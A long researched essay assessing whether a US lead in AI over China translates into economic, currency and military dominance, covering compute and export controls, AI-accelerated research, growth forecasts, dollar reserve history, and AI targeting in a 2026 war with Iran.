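The American lead is much larger in computing capacity than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that the Huawei site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, and they expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

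China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

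These comparisons leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese remote access to foreign computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it predates the American rule of November 2026 on remote access.

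Even with those chips, Chinese developers have much less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the overall American advantage in compute at around tenfold and says this gives the United States a lead of about seven months.

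Ten times the compute gives the United States a lead of only seven months because better methods keep reducing the compute a developer needs. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a tenth every year (an invented rate), a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would reach each level one year later. A lag of seven months would then mean that the follower had made up the other five by copying, by better engineering, or with chips that the comparison missed. American policy now aims to stop the copying and block access to the chips.

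### Controls and the ways around them

In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) names three American resources that have kept Chinese companies close to the frontier: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. Moonshot may have used all three. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the company almost certainly trained K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. He has a policy to defend, but if he is right, K3 shows that export controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, not that Chinese developers can do without them.

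A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting access to advanced AI chips. It requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A follower's lag grows until its next release, so its average lag includes about half the time between releases. Going from six months to twelve would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. China's overall lag might grow by less, because other Chinese companies might release models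 between Moonshot's.

Distillation is harder to stop with export controls, because a developer needs only an account. The most useful material is a record of a strong model working through a long job, such as reading code, trying a repair, running the tests and starting again when they fail. Qi recounts that in February Anthropic accused teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, and that it reported a larger campaign in September. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made this harder. The Chinese companies haven't confirmed all the details, and nobody outside them knows how much the material helped.

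Scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the scores on Artificial Analysis's index and found that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025. Distillation is one possible cause, and another is that following is easier than leading. Scaling01 doesn't consider the timing good evidence of distillation.

American companies copy Chinese ones too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. American companies have also learned from Chinese work on efficiency, and Qi thinks this is eroding the price advantage Chinese companies relied on.

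Export controls could narrow the gap in the long run by giving Huawei a large market without Nvidia in it. The food-delivery company Meituan has trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on about 50,000 Chinese chips, according to the newsletter ChinAI, which also says that reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu AI did the same are false. Meituan's model shows that Chinese companies can train a large model on domestic hardware, but not that they can train a frontier model on it. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often use incompatible software, which slows developers down.

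For the next year or two, the controls seem more likely to widen the gap. Parekh thinks the lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. Both wrote within two weeks of the new rule, too early to measure its effect. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, suggest separating what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. If the restrictions work, developers will soon learn how much China relied on the United States.

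### Whether a lead compounds

Michael's claim is much stronger if the lead keeps growing because AI speeds up the leader's own research.

There is now evidence of such a speed-up. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data. According to Qi, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, and judged that the company's use of AI in its own research was probably the main cause. METR also said that the estimate was quite uncertain and that other causes may have contributed. METR also measures the length of software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That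 length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that pace, a model five months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long.

The highest ECI score rose from 159.4 in April 2026 to 174 in November, a pace of about 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier trend. The increase is strikingly close to METR's, though two scores are weak evidence of a trend and Epoch AI adjusts the scale as new results come in.

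Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings, so the rise is more informative than the exact share. The figures also don't fit well with METR's account. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times faster, and the acceleration METR found began months before Claude led even 1% of the work. AI may have sped up the work that people still led, for example by writing most of their code, but extra money and compute could also explain some of the acceleration.

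How the gap with China changes depends mainly on whether Chinese research speeds up as well. Suppose the United States starts 7 points ahead on the ECI, which is six months of progress at the old pace of 14 points a year. The following table shows where the two countries would stand a year later at different research speeds.

| US pace (points a year) | Chinese pace | Gap in points | Lag in months |
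|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| 27 | 14 | 20 | 9 |
| 27 | 21 | 13 | 6 |
| 27 | 27 | 7 | 3 |

If only the United States speeds up, both the gap in ability and the lag in time grow. If China speeds up by about half as much, the lag stays near six months while the gap in ability almost doubles. A bank defending itself against the better model would then be worse off, even though China was no more months behind than a year earlier. Mowshowitz makes this point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

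Chinese developers have some of what they need to keep up. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which speeds up experiments. A Chinese company can also give its researchers its own best model, and so may get the same boost as its American rivals a few months later. But experiments also take compute, where China is weakest. Qi is worried because American companies are both using their models more in research and letting less of that ability reach rivals through distillation. Qi also says there isn't yet enough evidence that the two countries' research speeds have diverged.

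Forecasters disagree widely about how far the acceleration will go. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put full automation at around 2040. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. This milestone is much broader than automating AI research, and the panel answered before the advances of the summer and autumn.

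A 20% chance is too small to assume that the lead will run away and too large to ignore.

### Signs of a lasting or a closing lead

If several Chinese releases in a row were each further behind in ECI points, that would be good evidence of a lasting lead. A single disappointing model or a large gap in the months between releases would not be. The evidence would be stronger if private tests gave the same result and if METR found the same acceleration at other American companies that it found at Anthropic, with nothing similar in China. Moonshot's timetable offers an early test of the chip rules. K3 came out in July 2026, so a true successor early in 2027 would suggest that the new rule had done little. If no successor came out before that summer, the delay would fit what the company reportedly fears.

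It would take more than the excitement over K3 to show that China is closing the gap. A Chinese model would have to come close to the best American models on hard mathematics, hacking and long research tasks as well as on coding, and stay close after the next American release. If its developer had trained it on Chinese chips, without much help from American models, tighter controls could do little to slow it down. The clearest sign would be a Chinese company reaching an important new capability first, because it could not have distilled that capability from an American model.

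## Whether leading in AI brings economic dominance and protects the dollar

Suppose one country follows another's path of economic growth exactly, but reaches every point on it L years late. If output grows at a continuous rate of g a year, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = e^(gL)

apart from any difference in the size of the two economies. China's models trail American ones by something like seven months, or 0.6 years. If China's economy trailed by as much, the lag would give the United States an advantage of about 2% at 3% growth, a good rate for a rich country. The advantage would be about 20% at 30% growth and 82% at 100% growth.

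As with AI capability itself, the importance of a lag depends on how it compares with the time the economy takes to double. At 3% growth, doubling takes 23 years, and hardly anyone would notice a delay of seven months. At 100% growth, it takes about eight months, so the same delay puts the leader nearly a whole doubling ahead. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay about AI and poor countries, compares the effect to the Tour de France. When the road turns downhill, the gap between two riders grows in metres even though it stays the same in seconds.

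The advantage shrinks again once growth slows, because the follower reaches the same level seven months later. So even a big advantage becomes permanent only if the leader uses it before the follower catches up.

The lag in the formula is also a lag in using AI across an economy, which can differ a lot from the lag in AI models. Wages are one reason. Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* sets out the economic model behind that essay, in which firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person, so cheap labour delays automation. Suppose that labour for some task costs half as much in China as in the United States, after allowing for differences in productivity. If the cost of doing the task with AI falls tenfold a year, Chinese firms will automate it less than four months after American ones. If the task needs a robot whose cost falls by only 10% a year,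 the gap will be six and a half years. But China buys so many robots that wages clearly aren't the only factor, and subsidies are probably another.

### What AI has done to growth so far

Companies are spending so much on AI that it shows clearly in US economic statistics. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's first estimate. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that business investment rose at a 12.7% rate, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%.

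Much of this equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, statisticians add its price to investment and then subtract it as an import. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that a surge in imports of AI goods weighed on growth in the third quarter. After the government revised its figures in November, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment had added about as much to the quarter's growth as AI-related imports had subtracted, so buying computers and software added almost nothing on balance. The calculation leaves out the building of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers.

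Published estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth disagree, in large part because some economists subtract imports and others don't. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* collects three estimates for 2025, from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, gives an estimate for early 2026, which Axios summarised in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, has figures for the second quarter.

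| Source | Period | AI's part in US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92%, counting all information processing equipment and software |
| St. Louis Fed | Third quarter of 2025 | 39% |
| Hatzius | 2025 | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points, or 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% to 50%, before subtracting imports |
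| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Close to zero from computers and software, after subtracting imports |

Some AI spending also displaces other activity. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites reports that builders can't find workers, and says that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Without the AI boom, some of the workers building data centres would have been building something else. Prices for computers and related equipment, which used to fall year after year, rose at a 13.1% rate in the third quarter.

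None of this is yet the effect Michael's claim depends on. Building a data centre adds to GDP, like any construction, but AI makes a country durably richer only if people then produce more with it. Soto and colleagues note that measurable productivity gains from a general-purpose technology usually come after investment and adoption. Economists can't yet separate AI's effect on national productivity from other influences, and a rough calculation suggests why. In August 2025 Americans used generative AI for about 6% of their working hours. If we guess that it made them 25% more productive in those hours, total output would be 1.5% higher. That gain would be spread over nearly three years, and ordinary swings in productivity are big enough to hide it.

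### Forecasts from almost nothing to explosive growth

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize later that year, published one of the lowest serious forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. He estimated that within ten years AI could profitably take over about 4.6% of the tasks in the economy and would cut their cost by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The method is sound if the inputs are right, but he took them from studies of early chatbots and image recognition. AI agents can now finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, so the 4.6% figure is probably too low.

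Goldman Sachs was more optimistic in 2023. It estimated that widespread adoption could raise American productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, about as much as the electric motor or the personal computer did (collected in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, 2025). RAND, an American research institute, simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents, which can act on their own and copy themselves, could add 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, making the economy roughly twice as large after twenty years as it would otherwise be. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares nine such forecasts for the United States up to 2035, from Acemoglu's to one based on a model by Epoch AI, and its title refers to the gap between them.

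Explosive growth usually means 30% a year or more. The argument for it is that people are the one input an economy can't manufacture. If AI and robots could do all the work, firms could invest output in more "workers", which would produce more output to invest. In the simplest version,

growth rate = s × A − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is what one unit of machinery produces in a year, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out. With s at 30%, A at 0.5 and δ at 5%, the economy grows by 10% a year. If better technology raised A to 1.5, it would grow by 40%. Coefficient Giving cautions that this feedback makes a large take-off possible but doesn't determine its size, since land, energy or materials could run short. Someone also has to build the robots, and most economists expect no such acceleration.

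The table uses the lag formula to show how far ahead the leader would be under each forecast. It adds each forecast to ordinary growth of 2% a year, as AI Frontiers does where a forecast gives only the extra growth.

| Forecast | Growth a year | With a lag of 0.6 years | With a lag of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 1% | 11% |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 2% | 19% |
| RAND | 5.8% | 4% | 34% |
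| Explosive growth | 30% | 20% | 348% |

At market exchange rates, the American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's, and few people would call that dominance. A seven-month lead would change the ratio very little in every row but the last. A five-year lag would matter more, but it would have to come from slow adoption, because China's models are much less than five years behind.

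### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is the most careful attempt to support the strong reading through economics alone. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world. The essay examines whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody, by growing until it produced more than 99% of the world's output.

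Under ordinary exponential growth this can't happen. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the larger stays larger by the same proportion for ever. The essay therefore assumes that once AI and robots can do all the work, growth itself speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In its illustration, output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. A country's growth rate at any moment is then k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one starts at 60 and the other at 40, and k is such that they grow at first by 3% and 2% a year.

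| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy here follows the same path as the larger one, staying about 17 years behind throughout. It falls further and further behind in output because growth keeps accelerating, which means that g in the lag formula has no ceiling. Output in the equation becomes infinite in the 34th year, so no real economy could follow it all the way. Forethought needs the equation to hold only until output doubles every couple of years or faster, and thinks that doubling times of weeks are eventually possible.

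The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the other three quarters traded with one another, they would grow faster than it did, so the leader, or a bloc of allies, has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. For the United States alone, Forethought cites Britain, whose share of world output it says rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. Multiplying a 25% share by eight would put it above 100%, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight does give a share of about 70%.

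The precedent looks weaker on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which put Britain at about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. The same threefold rise would take the United States to roughly half of world output, right at the threshold. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses the same period to suggest that AI could separate leading countries from the rest as industry once did. But the original divergence was between a group of industrialising countries and everyone else, and Britain led that group at first but was later overtaken.

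Cutting off trade would also hurt any country that did it, since no country makes advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still be ahead afterwards, and could use the threat of a break to bargain for terms that kept it growing faster. It might also withdraw from trade gradually.

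Forethought is much less sure that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world if other countries can copy its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots then build more robots in Germany, and Germany grows as fast as America does. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid American companies to make enormously profitable sales to democratic allies as well as to China. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It considers such an effort most likely if the United States and its allies extended today's chip controls against authoritarian countries,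 though a small group that had seized power might also try it.

A commenter in an online discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks, spying and copying happen at human speed. If the leader's economy changed completely every few months, rivals might steal designs that were already obsolete. On that view, a head start of years would certainly be enough, and months might be, even for a small country, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is a good answer if the follower relies on human spies and engineers, but a weaker one if the follower can do the copying with its own AI that is only somewhat worse than the leader's.

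Forethought also considers how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system during its lead would keep its advantage after others caught up in technology. The essay does not settle whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

The essay calls its conclusions tentative and deliberately leaves out war, which Katzke and Futerman think a bid for dominance could provoke. The route to dominance it describes would also require Washington to refuse most of the foreign sales it now encourages.

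### Who keeps the gains

A country can lead in a technology and see most of the benefit go elsewhere. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the second half of the 20th century. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. Many of the customers for AI are foreign.

Prices for a given level of AI have fallen quickly. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, or pieces of words. Sixteen months later, it charged 15 cents for a smaller model that came close to GPT-4 on common tests. A company can still charge a lot for the newest abilities, but only until a rival matches them. Free open-weight models, most of the best of which are Chinese, limit what anyone can charge for older abilities. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect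 new frontier models to become commodities within months. They think lasting wealth will go to whoever controls the scarce things AI needs to be useful. As precedents, they cite Gutenberg, who went insolvent, and the great railway fortunes, which were made by men who never built a locomotive.

Early profits fit this. Nvidia made a net profit of $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion in the year to January 2025, while OpenAI, whose models ran on Nvidia's chips, reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024. Other AI profits are hard to trace because companies such as Microsoft and Google don't report them separately.

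So it matters which countries have the bottlenecks. The United States designs the chips and has the most money to invest. Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found that American spending on AI had already raised exports from the economies that supply the parts. All these suppliers are friendly to Washington, which helps it deny China chips, but they still keep their share of the money.

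China is strong in what AI will need if it spreads from office work to physical work. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and does nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing. It also refines around nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets of electric motors, including those in robots. In October 2025 China announced sweeping limits on rare earth exports. Three weeks later it suspended the limits as part of a truce in which the United States cut tariffs and paused some of its own export restrictions. The United States led in AI but hardly dominated China economically, since China could extract these terms from it.

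The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* adds that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, against 32% for American ones, and that China receives nearly 70% of AI patents. The patent share is weak evidence because Chinese officials long rewarded companies for filing patents. The share of researchers is better evidence, since people who can improve a model can usually help a factory use it.

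The gains also depend on competition among the AI companies. In Forethought's German example, a single American company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the factory's gains. If several companies compete, the price falls towards the cost of running the model, and the Germans keep most of the gains. American policy currently favours several strong companies, which is good for innovation and for customers everywhere, but less good for a country that wants to capture the whole benefit.

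American users may benefit more from AI than most. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) reports research that attributes part of America's economic advantage over Europe to its much higher investment in information technology. A similar advantage from AI would come from using it, wherever the models were made.

### What keeps the dollar on top

Central banks hold foreign currency to pay for imports and support their own currency in a crisis, so they want assets they can sell at once, in large amounts, at a predictable price. Habit matters too, since importers prefer the currency their suppliers already use. A large economy alone does not make a country's currency a major reserve currency. China has one of the two largest economies in the world, yet central banks hold only about 2% of their reserves in its currency, largely because Beijing restricts the movement of money across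 its borders.

Michael said that technology brings economic leadership, which he tied to the dollar. In American history, the dollar's leadership came long after economic leadership. The US economy overtook Britain's in total size in the early 1870s, but sterling remained the leading international currency for another forty to fifty years. Flandreau and Eichengreen (2012), in *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England*, date the dollar's rise in trade credit to the First World War and the years just after it. Older accounts put the change after the Second World War, which would make the delay about seventy years.

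Before 1914 the United States had no central bank, and the law kept most of its banks from financing foreign trade. The new Federal Reserve then created a market in dollar trade credit by standing ready to buy it, while the First World War drained Britain's finances. Flandreau and Eichengreen conclude that policy mattered as well as market forces, which challenges the popular idea that a currency's standing depends mainly on the size of its country's market. A large market was necessary, but the dollar benefited from it only after a war and the creation of a new institution. A similar delay between economic size and currency standing could protect the dollar if China took the lead in AI.

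Military alliances also matter a great deal to which currencies governments hold in reserve. *Mars or Mercury?* (Eichengreen, Mehl and Chitu, 2017) tested whether governments choose these currencies for commercial or security reasons. It used data on the reserves that 19 countries held in five currencies from 1890 to 1913, because most governments now keep the currency makeup of their reserves secret. Since alliances and reserves can each encourage the other, the researchers used the presence and rank of diplomats in earlier years, after removing the influence of trade, to isolate the effect of alliances.

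They found support for both motives. An alliance raised the share of the partner's currency in a country's reserves by about 30 percentage points. Russia, for example, held more French francs after it allied with France in 1894. Alliances may have a similar effect today, since countries that depend on the United States for their defence hold a much larger share of their reserves in dollars than countries with their own nuclear weapons do. The sample is small and old, and several of the countries in it were colonies with little choice of currency. But the effect is large, and it doesn't depend on who has the best technology.

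Eichengreen and colleagues also estimated that if the United States withdrew from its alliances, foreign governments would move about $750 billion out of dollar assets, and long-term American interest rates could rise by as much as 0.8 percentage points. An increase that large would eventually add about $240 billion a year to the interest on today's roughly $30 trillion of marketable federal debt, a serious sum but less than 1% of American GDP. An administration worried about the dollar might protect it better by reassuring its allies than by getting a model released a few months sooner.

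The dollar's share of reserves was 56.70% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 57.18% in the first, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). In 1999 it was about 71%. American companies came to dominate internet search, social media, smartphone software and then AI between 1999 and 2026, so technological leadership didn't stop the decline, though the decline might have been faster without it.

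Small quarterly changes in the reserve figures mean little. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that governments are moving dollars from official reserves to state banks and pension funds, which the usual figures miss. China's state banks now have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank. Even so, Mann (2026), in *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*, reports a survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds in which, for the first time, more planned to cut their dollar holdings over the coming decade than to raise them.

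American Global Strategies, a consultancy that favours racing, predicts in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that productivity gains from AI will strengthen the dollar's role. CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar* proposes that the United States sell AI computing through standard contracts priced in dollars, which firms could trade in advance as they do oil. Buyers would pay in a stablecoin, a digital token backed by dollar assets. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, thinks AI and payment companies may already be increasing dependence on the dollar without any such plan. It advises countries in the region to build their own data centres and ways to pay in local currencies.

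Khanna (2026), in *From petrodollar to AI dollar*, expects AI to raise demand for dollars but doubts that it can replace oil's role in the dollar system. In the 1970s oil exporters earned far more dollars than they could spend and put the surplus into American securities and banks. With AI, the United States is the seller. A foreign company that buys American computing needs dollars only briefly, to pay an American firm, so the sale leaves nobody abroad with surplus dollars to invest.

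The countries that sell hardware to America are more like the oil exporters. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, find that such investment booms are associated with a lasting deterioration in the American current account, which means foreigners build up more claims on the United States. If Taiwan and South Korea keep their earnings from these sales in dollars, the AI boom will support the currency through American imports. They would have the same surplus to invest even if America used the chips to train only the world's second-best models.

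## Whether leading in AI brings military dominance

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the fullest test so far of AI in a large military campaign. American forces used AI to choose targets and plan strikes against a country far behind the United States in the technology. If a lead in AI brings military dominance at all, it should have done so there. China would be a much harder opponent because it has good AI models, vast manufacturing capacity and nuclear weapons.

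### Intelligence and targeting

Armed forces collect far more pictures and signals than their analysts can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from its satellites. The Department of War uses the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, to address this problem.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's software marks possible targets in satellite and drone images, and an analyst confirms or rejects them. Maven puts the targets on one map with radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. It then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit a target by time, distance and fuel, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.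 In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

Against a major power, this speed would matter most for targets that move. In an invented example, a missile launcher stays in one place for an hour on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−t), or 5% after three hours and 78% after fifteen minutes. An army that cut its delay in striking from three hours to fifteen minutes would therefore hit about sixteen times as many of the launchers it found. In a war over Taiwan, faster strikes could help American forces hunting Chinese launchers, but they could equally help Chinese forces hunting American ships.

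Speed helps only if the software recognises targets reliably. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has improved since then, but camouflage also limits automatic targeting. A Ukrainian drone maker told the same outlet that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets for this reason.

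A language model can also produce a false target. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces had already begun preparing to seize the ship. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the command, has said that AI lets his forces carry out missions they could not have carried out a few years ago. He also warned that fakes made with simple AI tools are eroding commanders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

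### What AI achieved in Iran

With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. The joint American and Israeli attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, by the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defence sites.

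That averages about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's rate. The United States may have run short of targets worth hitting, or it may have been saving missiles. Either way, faster software for finding targets would not have helped much by then.

The war achieved much less politically. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force Tehran to negotiate away its nuclear programme had not succeeded by November. Khamenei's son now leads the country. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and that its effective blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had left few oil tankers willing to use the strait. President Trump acknowledged that the war had probably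 contributed to his party's losses in the November elections.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven helps an officer decide which radar to bomb next, but a president can't use it to predict how many radars a government will lose before it gives in, and some governments never give in to bombing, however accurate it is.

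The Nation (2026) counts the Iran war among the American wars, from Vietnam to Afghanistan, in which new technology failed to achieve the political aim. The Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner used as his model of what superintelligence could do, is a counterexample. The coalition's aim was to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, which it could do by destroying that army. Superior technology seems to bring victory more reliably when the aim is to destroy or expel a force than when it is to change what a government wants.

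Iran is strong evidence against the idea that a lead in today's AI lets a country impose its will. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has. The United States might also have achieved more with the same software and a better plan.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence still listed it as part of one.

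The published accounts disagree about how far AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. Albergotti's sources think that people had put the compound on a target list long before the war, and reviewers missed new walls, a separate entrance and public information about the school. Software that compared old and new images, or even an internet search, could have caught the mistake. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on a target list generated by AI without adequate human supervision.

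*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review, which Bloomberg described in September. Officials involved blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline names only the last of these and so overstates the finding. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had recorded that the site was a school, but that the people choosing targets missed this because their systems weren't connected.

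These accounts are compatible. People probably made the original error, and then fast software and fewer reviewers made it harder to catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of them in advance, so reviewers had more time than that for each, but a longer list and a smaller staff still leave less time per target. Lawfare similarly argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster, while the institution remains responsible for the data.

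The military has been slow to settle the matter. Investigators submitted their findings in April, but CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November, according to O'Connor.

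### Cheap drones and quick imitation in Ukraine

AI has helped change the war in Ukraine too, but neither side there has kept an advantage for long. Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military adoption predicts that cheap and easily absorbed innovations spread fast, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the world has entered an era of "precise mass". By this he means that almost any country, and some militias, can now make large numbers of accurate weapons. He added that this doesn't require ChatGPT or any other frontier model.

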